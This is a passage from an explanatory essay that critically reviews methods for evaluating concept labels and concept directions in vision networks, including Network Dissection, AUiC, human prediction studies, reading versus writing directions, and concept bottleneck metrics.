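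| | IoU | Complement IoU | Balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| all labels | 0.150 | 0.914 | 0.532 |
| half the labels deleted | 0.130 | 0.950 | 0.540 |

AUiC goes up when the labels get worse, and it would be higher for a random half of the concept than for the whole concept. Deleting labels shrinks the concept towards the size of the mask, so the two backgrounds match more closely, and this outweighs the loss in ordinary IoU.

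This could matter in practice because the "wood" and "foot" channels scored 0.53 in the AUiC paper. Unmodified layers score close to zero on AUiC, so most of their channels must be weak matches too. The labels from balanced IoU are therefore fairly reliable for strong detectors but may be too specific for weak ones.

### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels against human judgement. For each channel of the scene-recognising AlexNet that had a valid human description, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. A second group of raters judged the human descriptions again, which shows how far people agree with each other.

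| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human descriptions accepted again | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection's labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

People don't fully agree even about human descriptions, so the second row looks better when compared with the first. Network Dissection reaches 78% of the human level in conv5 but only 45% in conv1. Some rejected labels may also be reasonable, such as Network Dissection's "crosswalk" for a conv4 channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

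The study supports the labels in late layers, but it is weaker evidence for the scores. Bau and colleagues break the results down by layer, not by IoU, so we can't tell whether raters preferred the labels of channels with a high IoU. Raters also saw only images that activate the channel, so a rater who saw 15 dogs could truthfully agree that "animal" describes them. Their judgments therefore correspond to the measure that couldn't distinguish "pet" from "animal" and that never falls when labels are added.

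### Whether people can predict a channel

A stricter test is to ask people to predict how a channel will respond to new images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new photos activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image models, with 30 people judging each unit.

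In one condition, the example images were real photos. In the other, they came from feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates the unit strongly. People did better with real photos for every model, getting about 80% of the answers right.

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study, although most differences between models were not statistically significant when people saw real photos.

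The 80% also overstates how well people understood the channels, because the two new photos were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. A person can tell such extremes apart without knowing which borderline images fit a channel's concept. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when they chose less extreme photos.

These results only partly match rankings based on overlap. Network Dissection put ResNet and DenseNet well ahead of GoogLeNet, but people found units from all three about equally easy to predict. Width may explain much of this difference, since Network Dissection's count favours wide layers and the human score is an average per unit. The studies also used different versions of ResNet and DenseNet. Network Dissection's ranking covers only the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers. The two approaches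 give similar results for ConvNeXt, which also did badly in the tests by Godfrey and colleagues.

A clear advantage of the human test over Broden is that nobody has to name the concept. People might do very well on the channel that detects vertical rails, even though Broden has no label for it. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data, so someone could compute AUiC's score for the same units and check whether it predicts the human score. I think that would be more informative than comparing rankings of whole networks.

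### Why better human studies are rare

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study whose measure passed both label tests. Cost is one reason, since raters checking whether the label "animal" is too general must also look at inputs that don't activate the channel. For a rare concept, nearly all of those inputs are irrelevant.

A common shortcut is to measure the correlation between predicted and real activations on a mix of strongly activating and random inputs. Chiaburu and colleagues did this in their small 2026 user study and in the Autointerpretability Score. But correlation fails the extra labels test on such a mix, although it passes on ordinary samples.

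To see why, suppose 1% of images show dogs, another 1% show other pets, and someone labels a channel that detects dogs "pet". Five random images include one of the other pets only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the labels "dog" and "pet" lead to the same predictions and get the same score.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest either correcting the score for the uneven sampling or splitting the evaluation into two tests. People would judge whether strongly activating images show the concept, and an image generator would produce new examples of the concept to test whether they activate the channel. Combining the two results would penalise labels that are too general or too specific.

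### A concept can be readable and unused

Even if people understand a channel perfectly, the network may not use it. The next layer might multiply it by zero or cancel it against another channel. In the skin-lesion networks, a linear probe found dark rings even in the network that had never been trained on them.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* bases its critique of Network Dissection on this gap. In that paper, part of a network represents a concept only if it responds when the concept is present, and removing or changing it also removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a unit that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should leave the network unable to add.

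Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and the paper considers even that evidence weak. Besides the low IoU cut-off of 0.04, it objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's channels pass and that about three quarters of the dataset's concepts match no channel. It also objects that up to 37 channels match "airplane", which would be hard to explain if one channel stored the concept.

To test whether the network uses a channel, researchers remove it, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much accuracy falls. The paper cites a follow-up study by the Network Dissection team in which removing channels had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. The paper infers that removing all 37 airplane channels would probably do little harm as well.

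That inference is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose a network predicts "airplane" when A + B is above 0.5, and channels A and B both output 1 for every airplane. Removing either channel doesn't change the prediction for any airplane, because the other still outputs 1, but if both are removed the network never predicts "airplane". When a concept has many channels, we should therefore expect removing one to have little effect, but we can't infer what removing all 37 would do.

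Defenders also point out that Bau and colleagues found the ranking of networks stable when they changed the cut-off. This answers the charge that the ranking is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that an IoU of 0.04 is a good match.

The paper also cites experiments that penalised networks for having channels that respond selectively to one class. The penalty could improve accuracy, while encouraging selective channels reduced it. So networks don't need selective channels, but a network that has them may still use them.

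I think the critique shows that a high IoU doesn't prove a network stores a concept in one channel, but it is a weaker objection to using AUiC or Network Dissection as measures of readability. Bau and colleagues themselves used the rotation experiment to argue that interpretability is separate from how well a layer discriminates.

A convincing test of whether the network uses a concept would remove every channel that matches the concept and compare the damage with that from removing equally active channels that don't match it. The comparison is needed because removing any channel can give later layers inputs unlike those they saw in training. The damage should also be greatest for classes that depend on the concept.

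### Reading a concept and writing it

Testing a direction is harder than testing a channel because the best direction for reading a concept often differs from the direction along which the network encodes it. Doumanoglou and colleagues based their 2025 method on this difference.

Suppose a layer has two channels. A wheel raises channel A by 1, and brightness raises both channels equally. With α for the amount of wheel and β for brightness,

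A = α + β, B = β.

A wheel changes only A, so the network encodes "wheel" along (1, 0). But A also responds to brightness, so to read "wheel" we need A − B, which is the direction (1, −1).

Suppose we test whether the output depends on wheels by pushing the activations one step along the reading direction. A rises by 1 and B falls by 1, which is what the layer would output if there were two more units of wheel and one less of brightness. If the prediction changes, brightness may be the reason. Pushing along (1, 0) instead changes only the wheel.

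Probes find reading directions, so they are poor guides for interventions. To estimate the writing direction ŝ from a reading z, Doumanoglou and colleagues use

ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z),

where x is the layer's output at one location. This measures how much each channel changes, on average, when the reading rises by one. It can go wrong when concepts exclude each other, because more "car" then also means less "tree". They therefore use only locations where the detector finds the concept.

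The method recovered the correct directions in a synthetic dataset where they were known. For real networks, the researchers altered photos to increase a detector's reading and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the estimated writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that movement.

### More readable directions are not more influential

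Doumanoglou and colleagues used both directions to compare how well a concept can be read from a layer with how the network uses it there. They measured influence by pushing activations along a writing direction and recording how consistently the probability of each class rose or fell. A value of 0 means no consistent effect, and 1 means the probability always rose or always fell.

The table compares ordinary channels, the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which capture the most variance, and the version of the paper's own method that learns both directions together. Each set has as many directions as the layer has channels. S² adds up the IoU of the best detector for each concept.

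| Network | S², PCA | S², channels | S², learned | Influence, PCA | Influence, channels | Influence, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 37.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet | 3.1 | 7.1 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 3.6 | 16.6 | 36.0 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

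In four of the five networks, all but VGG16, the learned directions have at least about twice the S² of the channels but slightly less influence. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less readable directions mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a direction for a single concept affects only a few. The mixed directions would then get higher influence scores, because the score averages over all classes.

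I would not read much into the small differences in influence. The score counts only the sign of each change, so a tiny but consistent effect counts as much as a large one. EfficientNet and Inception-v3 also score close to the maximum, at 0.94 and 0.95, whichever directions we choose.

A different comparison shows the gap between readability and use more clearly. Some versions of the method also shift the activations to a point where every concept detector's output is uncertain, and train the directions so that the network's predictions are uncertain there too. The strictest version allows shifts only along the writing directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues then counted the directions that affect at least one class significantly more than random directions do.

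| Network | Directions | S² without this step | S² with it | Influential without it | Influential with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 291 | 304 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 93 | 673 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 370 | 1,353 |

In EfficientNet, the two sets of directions have almost the same S² readability scores, yet one has seven times as many influential directions. The readability scores alone would give no reason to prefer either set. The strict version also adds a term that keeps each reading direction separate from the writing directions of other concepts, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of where to push.

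Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their unsupervised writing directions in ResNet18 with supervised ones for the same concepts. The supervised direction counted as more influential in 34% of cases, and because this is below 50%, they conclude that supervised directions have less influence. But the supervised direction only counts as more influential if it exceeds every unsupervised direction with the same label. There are about 1.5 of those per concept, so we would expect this in only around 40% of cases if all the directions were equally influential, and the real difference is smaller than the comparison with 50% suggests.

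### When the important concept isn't in the picture

In some concept bottleneck models, we can see how the network uses a concept without removing anything. Each class score is a weighted sum of concept values, so a concept's contribution is its value times its weight. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) asked whether the concepts that contribute most are present in the image, and whether the model locates them correctly.

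The tests used post-hoc bottleneck models, which add concepts to an already trained network. For each of 112 bird concepts, such as "white throat", a linear classifier learns a direction from images with and without the concept. A final layer then predicts one of 200 species from the readings along these directions.

The concept existence metric is the share of a prediction's most important concepts that annotators marked as present. The most important concept was present in only 49% of test images, and in 55% of those where the model named the right species. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

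These figures may make the models look worse than they are. A negative reading multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. If the model gives "white throat" a low reading, and a low reading is evidence for a redstart, then "white throat" can be the top contributor because the bird doesn't have one. The metric would count this sensible use of the concept as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their readings alone, the top one was present 84% of the time. Reporting positive and negative readings separately would show how many of the failures are real.

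Results from the concept location metric are harder to dismiss. The metric needs only one annotated point for each body part, which takes much less work than drawing masks. Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap for each concept by weighting the activation maps with the concept's direction, then checked whether the centre of the corresponding body part fell in the most active region.

| Share of the image counted as active | Centre inside, top concept | Expected from a random region |
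|---|---|---|
| one twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| one quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| one half | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column, which is not in their table, assumes that the region is unrelated to the bird. The heatmaps do only slightly better than this baseline. Many covered the whole bird, including one for "grey leg" on a nuthatch, and one for "blue crown" highlighted an area near the leg. Either the directions detect things that accompany the concept, as *Probing the Probes* found for other linear probes, or this layer has already mixed information from across the bird.

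A third metric, for global importance, compares a concept's weights for all 200 species with how often annotators linked the concept to each species. The similarity was often low and sometimes negative, as for "black eye colour" (−0.63). However, adding the same number to a concept's weight for every species changes the similarity but not the model's predictions, because all the species' scores shift equally. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the model counts black eyes as evidence against the species that have them. Subtracting each concept's average weight and average annotation before comparing them would fix this problem.
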